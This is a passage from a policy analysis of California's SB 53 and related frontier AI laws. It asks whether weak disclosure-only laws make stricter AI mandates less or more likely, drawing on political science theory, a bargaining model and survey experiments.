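# Legislative fatigue and "already regulated" arguments after the first frontier AI laws

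## The first frontier AI laws and the claim that they slow the next ones

In September 2025 California became the first US state to enact a law on the companies that train the most powerful AI models. New York enacted one in December. Both laws rely mainly on disclosure. The companies must publish how they judge and limit the worst dangers of their models, and tell the state when something goes badly wrong. Neither law sets a safety standard that models must meet or requires an outside body to check the companies' work.

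People who want stricter AI rules disagree about whether starting with mild laws was a good idea. Some fear that a mild first law makes a stricter second one less likely, because lawmakers may think they have already dealt with the issue. Others expect a first law to make it easier to pass the next. This disagreement matters to anyone deciding whether to support a weak bill.

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most powerful AI models. The California and New York laws, and a later one in Illinois (SB 315), set the threshold at models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A safety framework is the document in which a developer sets out how it assesses and limits the catastrophic risks of its models. A transparency-only law requires developers only to disclose their safety practices and report incidents. A further mandate is any duty beyond disclosure, such as a safety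 standard, a tested ability to shut a model down, or an independent audit, in which an outside body checks whether a developer follows its framework or meets a standard.

### What California's SB 53 requires

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill. The full text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law places its heaviest duties on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet, counted five companies that the law covers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

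A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. Among other things, the framework must describe how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, what it then does, whether it uses outside assessors, and how it protects the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) from theft. "Catastrophic risk" covers only a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

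Developers publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. Large companies include a summary of their risk assessments and of how far outside evaluators took part. Companies also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The threshold for an incident is high; for example, theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury.

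The statute also protects employees whose job is to deal with such risks when they report a serious danger or a breach of the law. A large developer that breaks the rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can sue to recover.

One of these duties goes a little beyond disclosure, because a company that fails to follow its own framework breaks the law. But the company writes the framework, and may change it if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The statute sets no minimum standard for the framework. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* lists the main omissions: no independent audit, no ban on deploying a dangerous model, no requirement that companies be able to shut one down, and no dedicated regulator. Companies may also redact trade secrets, and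 as San Francisco Public Press pointed out, the law gives the state no power to see the redacted text.

### The veto that led to it

Most of what SB 53 lacks was in an earlier bill, SB 1047, which Wiener introduced in February 2024. The original version would have required developers to test their most powerful models before release and determine that they lacked hazardous capabilities, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), in its analysis of SB 53, SB 1047 would have set up a state board for frontier models, required a full shutdown capability before training began, made developers hire outside auditors, and banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk. Penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train a model, and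 30% for repeat offences. San Francisco Public Press reported that 165 companies and organisations registered their opposition.

Newsom vetoed it. In his veto message, which the committee quotes, he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models might give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller ones proved just as dangerous. He convened a group of experts, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. Their June 2025 report covered transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation, and Wiener based SB 53 on it.

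Even this milder bill was weakened in the Assembly. An earlier version required independent audits from 2030 and allowed penalties of up to $10 million. Amendments in the last weeks of the session removed the audit requirement and cut the maximum penalty to $1 million. The committee says these changes were meant to address opponents' concerns. The Assembly passed the amended bill 57 to 7, and the Senate passed it 29 to 8. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* had already called it a watered-down successor to SB 1047. It quoted Dean Ball, a former White House adviser and prominent critic of the 2024 bill, who thought the new bill had a roughly 75% chance of being signed.

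New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and the legislature amended in 2026, likewise requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The act does not require an independent audit.

### The fatigue claim

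The fatigue claim is that passing a transparency-only law makes further mandates less likely to pass. It combines three mechanisms that are worth separating because they affect different people.

A legislator who voted for SB 53, or a voter who read about it, may conclude that AI safety has been dealt with and stop asking for further action.

Once a statute covers safety frameworks and incidents, a company can oppose an audit bill by calling it redundant or by warning that it conflicts with rules the company already follows. This "already regulated" argument can succeed even with a legislator who knows how little the existing law requires, because it gives them a respectable reason to vote no.

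Attention may also move elsewhere after a first law passes. Committees have limited time, and advocacy groups are small. A senator whose bill has been signed has less reason to spend another session on the subject, whatever he thinks of the bill.

In *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 8 June 2026, Michael Dickens (2026) listed "regulation fatigue" among the drawbacks of weak laws. He illustrated it with an imagined question, "we already have these rules in place, why do we need more?", which combines the settled-issue and duplication mechanisms. He did not assert that this fatigue happens. He had looked for evidence on whether small regulations lead to large ones or prevent them, and judged what he found inconclusive in both directions.

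Dickens wants an international ban on superintelligent AI until someone can prove it safe, so he has reason to worry about half-measures, but he still calls weak regulations good and strong ones a lot better. He is more concerned about time, since advocates who spend a year on a disclosure bill could have spent it on something stronger. He thinks a group that merely endorsed SB 53 and the RAISE Act gave up little even in this respect, because neither bill was competing with a stronger one.

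A firmer statement of the claim came earlier, about SB 1047. In August 2024, after Wiener had softened the bill but before the veto, the founders of the Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, complained that the tech lobby had left it toothless. Eleveld and Jaisimha (2024), in *California SB 1047*, feared that passing the weakened bill would let lawmakers ignore AI regulation in later sessions, in the mistaken belief that it "took care of all that". This is the fatigue claim made outright, but it is a fear rather than a finding, and it comes from people who lobby for such laws. The same paragraph also expresses the opposite hope, that later policymakers would build on the bill. Concern about fatigue did not stop the coalition from backing SB 53 a year later, when it appeared on the committee's list of supporters, even though SB 53 was much weaker than the bill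 its founders had called a lapdog.

Critics of SB 53 came close to claiming that it would slow later laws. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* argues that a regime of this kind would not have prevented Chernobyl but would have created "an appearance of regulatory oversight". The settled-issue mechanism depends on such an appearance. The essay's objection, however, is that the law is too weak for the danger, and it ends by calling the law a start. Hamid Ekbia, who directs an institute on autonomous systems at Syracuse University, told Munoz (2025), in *California's AI Transparency Law 'Best We Could Hope For' in Current Climate*, that SB 53 was perhaps the best available given the current mood against regulation. If he is right, the obstacle to stronger laws predates SB 53.

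Newsom's warning about a "false sense of security" in his veto message is a kind of fatigue argument, since it supposes that a partial law will make people think the problem is under control. He used it against the stricter bill, objecting that the bill left out small models. A year later he signed a weaker law that also leaves them out. People who want less regulation can therefore use the argument as well as people who want more, and its appearance in a speech or a letter is little evidence of whether the effect is real.

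The duplication mechanism has a similar complication, because opponents can argue that existing law is enough even without a frontier AI law to point to. In 2025 the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups told the committee that the state's general whistleblower law already covered reports about AI safety. If companies call some future audit bill redundant, only the opposition that would not have arisen anyway can be attributed to SB 53.

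The duties in SB 53 are cumulative with those under any other law, so a company could not easily argue in court that SB 53 excuses it from a later state mandate. But SB 53 also preempts, or overrides, any city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 on frontier developers' management of catastrophic risk. The first law therefore did block later local rules on this subject, through an express clause rather than legislative fatigue.

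### The stepping-stone claim

The rival claim is that a first law raises the chance of further mandates, by producing evidence, institutions and precedent.

SB 53's supporters stress that the law will produce evidence. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsoring organisations, told San Francisco Public Press that its transparency rules were "evidence-generating policy" that would help target later regulation, since nobody yet knows what all the harms will be. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* likewise treats the law as structured transparency first, with rules to follow once there is evidence to base them on.

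The statute supports this reading up to a point. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must do the same for whistleblower reports. The state's Department of Technology must advise each year on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. This gives the legislature a regular occasion to return to the subject. But the reports will be anonymised and aggregated, and they may contain very little because the threshold for an incident is so high. The department's advice concerns who the law covers, not what they must do. In its findings, the legislature does say that more legislation may be needed, but it mentions this only for smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, that turn out to be dangerous. The act does not set a date for reconsidering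 audits.

In 2024, the argument was that a first law would set a precedent. In *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus hoped that SB 1047 would make AI regulation seem normal and discredit the prediction that any such law must ruin the industry. He thought the larger work could begin after that. Newsom made a related point in his signing statement for SB 53, presenting the law as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

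Some of the bill's opponents also saw it as a stepping stone to further regulation. Just before the final votes, Albergotti (2025), in *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks*, reported that AI companies opposed this modest measure because they saw it as the first step down a slippery slope. OpenAI compared it to the California Environmental Quality Act of 1970, which, according to Albergotti, looked like a simple requirement but ended up tying up much of the state's building in litigation. The opposition of companies with good lobbyists to a weak bill is some evidence that it could lead to more regulation, though they also had an obvious motive to exaggerate that risk. After Newsom signed the bill, Meta told KQED (*Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*) that the law was a positive step towards balanced regulation. A company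 might say that if it had stopped worrying that the law would lead to more regulation, or if it hoped that no more would follow.

### What each claim predicts

If the fatigue claim is right, a state with a transparency-only law should pass fewer further mandates than a similar state without one. The causes should also be observable. Opponents of an audit bill would cite the existing law, and some legislators would repeat this argument when explaining their votes. Sponsors would move on to other subjects. People who have heard about the existing law would support a stronger one less than people who have not, an effect known as crowding out.

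If the stepping-stone claim is right, further mandates should come sooner where a first law exists, and they should visibly build on it. Sponsors of the later bills would quote incident reports filed under the first law, borrow its definitions, and give new powers to the offices it set up. Companies that had complied without trouble would find it harder to argue that new mandates would be ruinous.

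Both the fatigue claim and the stepping-stone claim compare what happened after a first law with what would have happened without it, which nobody observes. So although Illinois passed SB 315 after the California law, and California's own audit laws followed in 2026, this sequence doesn't establish that the first law was a stepping stone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state without a disclosure law has a 60% chance of passing an audit law within two years, and that having a disclosure law cuts this to 40%. Fatigue would then be real and large, yet about two in five states with a disclosure law would still pass an audit law, and in each of them the first law would look like a stepping stone. If a first law instead raised the chance from 5% to 15%, the stepping-stone claim would be true, even though no audit law would follow in 85% of cases.

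Common causes also make it harder to tell whether a weak law affects later ones. Dickens notes that a weak law and a later strong law may both result from growing public demand for regulation, with neither causing the other. A common cause can also make a weak law appear to block stronger ones. Legislatures tend to pass weak laws where strong ones have just failed, so a long period without stronger legislation may only reflect the resistance that made the first law weak. California in 2025 fits this pattern well. Newsom, whose consent decided the matter, had refused audits and shutdown requirements before SB 53 existed.

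It would be wrong to judge SB 53 against SB 1047, which was no longer an option. Dickens compares SB 53 with no law at all, which is the right comparison for an outside group deciding whether to endorse the finished bill. The legislators who negotiated the bill also had the option of keeping its audit clause. Whether Newsom would have signed that version is unknown, and much of the disagreement about legislative fatigue depends on similar guesses.

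Researchers can study the mechanisms by asking whether people's support for a strong rule falls when they learn of a weak one, whether legislators actually cite the existing law as a reason not to pass another, and what happened in other industries over decades. The AI record covers only months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, judged it too early to assess in detail how SB 53 and similar laws would affect companies' risk management. There has been even less time for the first laws to produce evidence that informs later ones. California's first yearly reports to the legislature are not due until January 2027, so they cannot have contributed to any mandate passed before then.

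## Theories of how one law affects the next

The first frontier AI laws are so recent that most of the argument about legislative fatigue rests on theories developed for other policy issues, such as smog, school budgets and toxic chemicals. Some of these theories explain why a first law might be the last for a while, and others explain why a first law tends to grow. Several could explain either outcome, depending on who holds power and who is paying attention.

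### Public attention and policy windows

Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, argued that the American public rarely stays interested in one domestic problem for long, even if it remains unsolved. The article, much of which is reprinted in *Issue-attention cycle* (2018), describes five stages. At first only some experts and interest groups worry about a bad condition. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, which is confident that government can fix the problem quickly. In the third stage, people learn what a solution would cost and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. In the fourth, interest declines as people become discouraged, uneasy or bored and a newer problem draws attention. The last stage is a long "twilight realm" with occasional bursts of attention.

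In Downs's account, the public loses interest because a solution turns out to be expensive, whether or not people believe the legislature has already provided one. If he is right, attention to AI safety would fade even if Newsom had not signed SB 53. A weak law passed while people were alarmed might then be the main gain advocates could keep from that period. Downs noted that institutions created at the height of interest almost always persist, and that problems that have been through the cycle get more attention afterwards than they did before the public discovered them. His example of a lasting institution was the Office of Economic Opportunity, created during the War on Poverty in the 1960s and still running programmes in 1972.

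Downs thought this cycle applies only to problems with three features: most people are not suffering much, the harm comes from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and the subject is no longer exciting. Frontier AI arguably has the first two. Whether it has the third depends on events. Downs observed that interest in the causes of urban riots fell once television stopped showing riots every night, and the AI incidents of 2026 have given news outlets something to show.

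Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested Anthony Downs's ideas on the US federal government. They coded 2,071 cases between March 1933 and July 1982 in which the government created, replaced or abolished an organisation, and sorted them by policy area and decade. Activity had a clear peak in almost every area. In eleven of the twelve areas they could compare with opinion polls, it peaked in the same decade as public concern or in the next one, so a loss of public interest probably matters for new laws. But in the areas with enough data on both sides of the peak, activity averaged 66% higher after the peak than before it.

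The 66% figure is less reliable than it looks. The last "decade" in the data covers twelve and a half years, because it includes 1980 to mid-1982, while the first covers less than seven. When the published counts are converted to yearly rates, changes in welfare organisations roughly doubled after their 1960s peak, from about 1.0 to 2.0 a year, but changes in transportation fell from about 2.2 to 1.8. Reorganising an agency is also different from passing a stricter law. Still, the data give little support to the idea that a burst of government activity is normally followed by inactivity.

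John Kingdon's theory of policy windows is closer to the fatigue claim. *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity* describes his three streams as problems, policy ideas and politics. According to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), the streams flow independently, and public feedback on programmes or a major event may turn a condition into a recognised problem. When the three streams come together, a window opens briefly. Advocates who miss it must, in Kingdon's words, "bide their time until the next opportunity comes along".

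A weak law can close such a window. Kingdon wrote that windows sometimes close because the people involved feel they have dealt with the problem by enacting something, which is almost exactly the settled-issue mechanism. But the proposals survive. After the veto of SB 1047, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection revived that bill's audit requirement in SB 53. The Assembly later took it out, but the next sponsor has a draft to work from. On Kingdon's account, fatigue delays further legislation until something opens another window, and the delay will be short if AI systems keep causing alarming events.

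### Reassurance and voluntary restraint

In passages quoted in Econlib's *a must read* (2010), the political scientist Murray Edelman wrote that regulatory statutes frequently fail to give unorganised groups the promised benefits, and that those groups often show "little tendency to protest". He thought the public often wants reassurance that someone is in charge, and that a statute can provide it without changing much.

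If SB 53 reassured people in the way Edelman describes, they would mostly be voters. The bill's sponsors, Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, know what it leaves out, so its signing is unlikely to stop them asking for more. Edelman's mechanism therefore matters only so far as legislators respond to the general public rather than to organised groups. It is also hard to confirm, because people may be quiet only because they never heard of the law.

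Companies may be able to calm their critics without a statute. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) modelled firms that restrain themselves to forestall regulation. In their model, political campaigns are costly for consumers, so firms can prevent one by conceding enough that the remaining gains are not worth the cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strict rule is worth $10 million to a citizens' group and a campaign for it costs $4 million. The group campaigns, for a net gain of $6 million. If the firms voluntarily provide slightly more than $6 million of protection, a campaign could win less than $4 million more, so the group does not campaign.

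The group in this example loses nothing, because it gets slightly more without a campaign than the $6 million it would have netted from one. But other people may also benefit from the strict rule. A catastrophe caused by an AI system could hurt millions of people who were never in a position to weigh the cost of a campaign, and an offer that satisfies the organised groups may leave those people badly protected.

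Maxwell and colleagues also studied releases of toxic chemicals. They used membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that firms cut their releases when the threat grew. This is much stronger evidence that firms restrain themselves under threat than that their restraint prevented a law. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, by Egorov and Harstad, finds a similar motive in a model of a game between a firm and activists. When a regulator is present, the firm regulates itself to forestall public rules, while the activists boycott it to make such rules more likely. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* tests the idea that self-regulation can forestall public rules in experiments with voters, activists and officials.

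These models are about voluntary measures, which a company can drop once the threat has passed, whereas it can't repeal a statute like SB 53. But each company writes its own framework under SB 53, so the law's central duty is close to self-regulation backed by a fine. A company that feared audits could reasonably see such a law as a small concession.

### Policy feedback

The main theory behind the stepping-stone claim is policy feedback, the idea that a policy changes the politics of the issue it addresses. Paul Pierson's *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993) is a classic statement of it. Policies give some groups money, jobs or legal rights, which those groups then organise to defend. They also influence what citizens and officials think government should be responsible for. Public pensions, for example, give retired people a reason to take part in politics and the means to do it.

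Peters and Hogwood described how an existing policy changes the next debate on the same subject. Nobody has to establish that government should be involved, because it already is. There is now an organisation that works mainly on the issue and has the resources to promote or resist change. The policy may also have a defined clientele, often with a right to be consulted.

SB 53 does well on the first of these and poorly on the others. It makes catastrophic AI risk a normal subject for state law. But it has no dedicated regulator, so the work falls to offices with many other duties. The July 2025 version would have let the Attorney General use regulations to change which developers counted as large. The final law leaves that decision to the legislature, so the law cannot grow much without another vote.

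SB 53 also has few beneficiaries who would defend it, because a safety framework doesn't give people a benefit they notice, as a pension does. Independent auditors could have filled this role. The committee set its audit requirement for 2030 to give a young auditing industry time to grow. By removing the requirement, the Assembly removed that industry's guaranteed customers, and with them a lobby that would have had a commercial reason to defend audits and ask for more.

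Feedback can also entrench a weak law. The people who deal with SB 53 most closely are probably the compliance staff of the companies it covers, and they have reason to resist new rules because they built their procedures around the existing ones. *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics* distinguishes policies that specialists handle with little public attention from policies that provoke open debate and struggles over institutions. A disclosure law could easily become the first kind, with a few officials and company lawyers adjusting the details and nobody raising the question of audits.

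Alan Jacobs and Kent Weaver, in *When Policies Undo Themselves* (2015), argued that policies can also undermine their own support. A policy may impose losses that organised groups did not expect, or people may come to see better alternatives while it is in force. For a weak law, this could lead to either repeal or a stronger replacement. Companies might use its costs to argue for repeal. But if a company fully followed its published framework and a disaster happened anyway, advocates would have a strong case that companies should not write their own standards. The settled-issue mechanism assumes that people are satisfied because a law exists. If they judge the law by its results, its weakness may become a reason to replace it.

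### Disclosure as a source of evidence

Supporters of SB 53 mostly relied on a narrower form of feedback, in which the law produces information that later lawmakers use. The committee's analysis of the bill quoted a warning from the International AI Safety Report that rules based on thin evidence might prove useless, but waiting for better evidence might leave society unprepared.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by thirteen authors led by Scott Singer, presents SB 53 as a way to ease this dilemma. Frontier developers have much of the relevant expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices but makes them disclose the evidence behind those practices. Government bodies then check the companies' claims, and lawmakers use what they learn to write better rules. The report states that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". It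 recommends that California strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research.

They also think that California's early decisions, such as how much detail to require in a framework, will shape its approach for years. That is a reason to get the details right and to worry about starting with weak ones. Two of them have been involved in the state's policy themselves. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar helped lead the expert group whose 2025 report first proposed "trust but verify", and Michael Chen now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Chen's move is a small example of feedback, since an office with no special interest in AI has gained someone who has studied how the law should work.

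Evidence from a disclosure law can make further regulation more likely, though it does not always do so. Suppose a lawmaker thinks there is a 20% chance that audits are necessary, and will vote for them only if his estimate rises above 50%. Without new evidence he always votes no. Now suppose that disclosure has a 30% chance of raising his estimate to 60%, and a 70% chance of lowering it to about 3%. The average is still 20%, as it must be if he reasons consistently, because someone who expects to be more worried next year should be more worried already. But there is now a 30% chance that he will support audits.

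If his estimate had started at 60%, the advocates could only have lost his vote by disclosing. The evidence argument is therefore strongest where the pivotal lawmaker is a sceptic. California in 2025 seems to have fit this description, because Newsom had complained when he vetoed SB 1047 that the bill was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems.

The promise of evidence also gives opponents of audits an argument for waiting. Until the first official summaries arrive, they can argue that it is too early to decide, and if the summaries contain little, they can argue that audits are unnecessary.

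### A worked example

Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal (1978) showed in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* that an existing measure can limit the next one even if it has no effect on anybody's attention, beliefs or interests. They studied referendums on local spending, in which an official such as a school superintendent proposes a budget and voters can only accept it or keep the status quo. The worse the status quo, the more spending voters will accept to avoid it. In one of their examples, voters may approve a larger bridge than they would like if the old one is terrible, but will approve only something more modest if the old one is decent.

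To apply this to AI, put the strictness of the law on a scale from 0, meaning no law, to 12. The pivotal lawmaker, whose consent decides whether a bill passes, would ideally choose 6. An advocate wants 10 and can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Assume that the lawmaker dislikes a law that is too strict exactly as much as one that is too lax by the same amount. He will then accept any bill that is no further from 6 than the existing law is. (In symbols, if his ideal is *m* and the existing law is at *q*, below *m*, the strictest bill he accepts is 2*m* − *q*.)

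With no law, the status quo is six steps from his ideal, so he will accept anything up to 12, and the advocate gets 10. With a first law at 3, the status quo is only three steps from his ideal, so he will reject anything above 9. With a first law at 5, the limit is 7.

| Existing law | Lawmaker's ideal | Strictest bill he accepts | What the advocate gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 12 | 10 |
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
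| 3 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 8 (after an incident) | 13 | 10 |

The lawmaker in this example says no because he has less to lose by refusing, not because he is tired of the subject or has been misled. A first law hurts the advocate when it is good enough for the lawmaker to live with. A very weak law, at 2 or below, does no harm because 10 is still within the limit.

An incident can undo this damage. If it moves the lawmaker's ideal to 8 while the law stands at 3, the limit rises to 13, which is off the scale, so 10 passes again. Even a move to 6.5 would be enough. The limit falls by one for each step of strictness in the first law and rises by two for each step in the lawmaker's ideal. So if a first law at 3 produced evidence that raised his ideal by more than 1.5, he would accept a stricter bill than he would have with no first law. The bargaining effect and policy feedback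 can both be real, and the net result depends on their relative size.

In every row of the table, a stricter law still passes. Because of the first law, a state with a law at 3 gets one at 9 instead of 10. This supports the fatigue claim only where advocates can't weaken the further mandate. If independent audits require a 10, because a weaker audit would be worthless, then a first law at 3 blocks them.

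Oregon's school budget votes offer some evidence that the bargaining effect occurs in practice. Before 1987, if voters rejected a school district's proposed operating levy, the district was often left with very little or even no spending from that levy. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed districts at least the previous year's spending in dollar terms. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that the safety net sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the low fallback.

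Romer and Rosenthal argued that making a programme expire unless the legislature renews it, which is meant to control spending, may strengthen the agency that runs it if nobody wants to lose the programme. By the same logic, a disclosure law that expired after a few years would return the fallback to 0 and restore the advocate's bargaining power, but it could also leave the state with no law.

### How well the model fits California

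The model assumes a single vote, full knowledge of what voters want, one person with a monopoly on proposals, and voters who each have one favourite level and like other levels less the further they are from it. Oregon's school referendums came reasonably close to meeting these assumptions, but a state legislature doesn't.

The monopoly on proposals is the model's most important assumption. If anyone can offer an amendment, competition pulls the bill towards the pivotal lawmaker's ideal of 6 whether the existing law is at 0, 3 or 5, so the first law makes no difference. Wiener had no monopoly over SB 53, since the Assembly took out its audits. The governor's decision is closer to the model, because a California governor has to sign or veto a policy bill as it stands. But sponsors negotiate with the governor's office beforehand, so even the final bill is not entirely a take-it-or-leave-it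 offer.

Legislatures also vote every year. Romer and Rosenthal (1979), in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*, considered sequences of elections, and Ingberman (1985), in *Running against the status quo*, extended the analysis to repeated votes by people who do not look ahead. In the AI example, repeated votes do not help the advocate move the law from 9 to 10. A law at 9 is already stricter than the lawmaker's ideal, so he will reject anything stricter unless his views change a great deal. But the first law has some value that a single-vote analysis leaves out. A state that passes a law at 3 and later moves to 9 has some protection during the years when a state waiting for 10 has none.

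The limits of 12, 9 and 7, for existing laws at 0, 3 and 5, assume that the lawmaker dislikes excess strictness and excess laxity equally. If he minds excess strictness twice as much, the limits fall to 9, 7.5 and 6.5, but a stricter existing law still lowers the limit. A lawmaker who wants either a full federal regime or nothing would be a more serious problem for the model, because he might prefer no law to a moderate one.

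The example's most doubtful assumption, as applied to California, is that the strict bill passes if no weak law already exists. California had no such law in 2024, and Newsom still vetoed SB 1047. If that bill was at 10 on the scale, his ideal must have been below 5, since otherwise 10 would have been at least as good for him as no law. The strict bill was not available, so SB 53 cannot have deprived advocates of the chance to pass it in 2025.

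SB 53 may still have reduced advocates' bargaining power in the meantime. Suppose its strictness is 3 and Newsom's ideal was 4. He would have accepted a bill as strict as 8 before signing SB 53, but only 5 afterwards. If his ideal was 1.5, however, 3 was already the most he would sign, so SB 53 did not reduce the bargaining power advocates had at the time. The late amendments that weakened the bill suggest that its negotiators thought they were near the limit of what he would sign, though nobody tested this.

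Newsom's objection may also not fit on a single scale of strictness. Taken at face value, his veto message leaves open that he would have signed an equally strict bill with wider coverage and better evidence behind it. However, he accepted the same gap in coverage in SB 53, so strictness was probably a large part of his objection.

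## Experiments on whether small measures reduce support for large ones

In Romer and Rosenthal's bargaining model, a weak law can block a stronger one even if nobody changes their mind about the problem. The settled-issue mechanism, by contrast, requires a weak measure to make people want a strong one less. Researchers can test for this crowding out directly in an experiment by offering a weak measure to some randomly chosen people, withholding it from others, and asking everyone about the strong one. Because the groups are assigned at random, background causes such as growing public demand for regulation should affect both equally.

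The main experiments deal with the environment and pensions, not AI. In most of them, the weak measure reduced support for the strong one, typically by 8 to 20 points.

### Voluntary programmes and strict rules

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz of Stanford University tested the strategy that Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett had modelled, in which companies restrain themselves to head off regulation. They surveyed American voters, activists and officials about six environmental proposals, such as a ban on selling bluefin tuna and a rule that all new cars get at least 60 miles per gallon.

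The exact questions are in an appendix by Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), *Supporting Information for Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* Respondents first said whether the government should adopt a strict rule, such as a ban on plastic containers for prepackaged food and drink. They then read about a milder step that companies might take voluntarily, and answered again. In the plastics programme, containers had at least 70% recycled content in the ambitious version and 30% in the modest one. Either all manufacturers or only half took part.

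The activists were 2,374 people connected with the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, and 1,722 people who had signed a climate change petition. The voters were 1,708 adults chosen to resemble the US population. A 2015 survey of officials received 923 responses, and a 2016 survey received 608.

The team converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 100. Among the Audubon group, support for the strict rule fell by about 20 points when every company joined an ambitious programme, and by 13 to 16 when every company joined a modest one. When only half the companies joined, it fell by 3 points at most. Support among the officials surveyed in 2015 fell less, by 11 or 12 points when every company joined an ambitious programme, by 7 to 10 when every company joined a modest one, and by almost nothing when only half joined. Voters also responded mainly to how many companies took part, and did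 not distinguish between ambitious and modest programmes.

In the 2016 survey, Malhotra and colleagues varied company participation in smaller steps. Officials' support for the strict rule fell by about 8 points if 95% of companies joined and by about 14 points if all of them did.

Some of this drop in support is sensible. If every car maker has already promised 50 miles per gallon, a rule requiring 60 achieves less, and someone who previously thought it barely worth the cost should now oppose it. Romer and Rosenthal's lawmaker reasons the same way when he rejects a strict bill because the existing law is tolerable. The experiments therefore can't show that people who changed their answers were complacent.

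But people carefully weighing the benefits should have cared more about how much the companies were doing. Suppose all the plastics manufacturers are the same size, and those outside the programme use no recycled material. If half of them use 70% recycled content, the industry averages 35%, compared with 30% if all of them join the modest programme. Yet across the six issues, the modest programme with full participation reduced support far more than the ambitious one with half. Respondents may have had a good reason, since only a law can compel companies that refuse to volunteer. They may also have taken full participation as a sign that someone had dealt with the problem.

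SB 53 resembles the modest programme with full participation. It covers every large frontier developer but requires fairly little of them. If people react to laws as they reacted to these programmes, a weak law that applies to a whole industry could reassure them almost as much as a strong one.

Malhotra (2019) described simulations in which the side wanting strict regulation prevailed in 68% of cases when companies did nothing. The figure fell to 16% when the whole industry adopted a modest programme, and to 4% when it adopted an ambitious one. Such large changes are possible because a small shift in opinion can reverse a close decision. If 55% of people favour a rule and one in five of them changes sides, support falls to 44%. A real contest would also involve lobbying, money and party loyalty.

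In 2018, Malhotra and colleagues used two further experiments to test whether respondents had changed their answers because the survey asked the same question twice, which could have hinted that a change was expected. One experiment was on bluefin tuna and the other on a class of insecticides, each with about 2,000 people recruited online. Some participants answered the question both before and after reading about the programme, while others answered only afterwards. The effects were nearly the same, so the repeated question was not responsible.

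The wording is a more serious concern. The follow-up question described companies taking steps "without being required by the government" and then asked whether the government should act, which draws attention to the voluntary programme just as people are deciding about the rule. A voter who read about SB 53 several months ago is unlikely to think about it as much when a pollster asks about audits.

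### A green default and a carbon tax

Another series of six experiments, published in 2019, comes closer to testing whether one law reduces support for the next, because the weak measure was a government rule. The rule required large electricity providers to enrol customers in a renewable energy plan unless the customers opted out. Behavioural scientists call this kind of measure a nudge, because it steers people without forbidding anything. The strong measure was a carbon tax of $40 a ton.

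In the first experiment, 201 people recruited online read about both measures and imagined themselves as policymakers. Half of them could introduce the tax or do nothing, and 70.3% of that group chose the tax. The others could introduce the tax, the green default, both or neither, and only 55% of them chose the tax, with or without the default.

The later experiments changed the design in several ways. The table shows support for the strong measure, which was the carbon tax unless noted otherwise. In experiments 1A to 2, "without" means participants could not choose the weak measure. In the other experiments, it means they decided whether to support the strong measure before they heard about the weak one.

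| Experiment | Participants | Support without the weak measure | Support with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 201 online | 70.3% | 55.0% |
| 1B, tax described briefly | 401 online | 71.9% | 63.4% |
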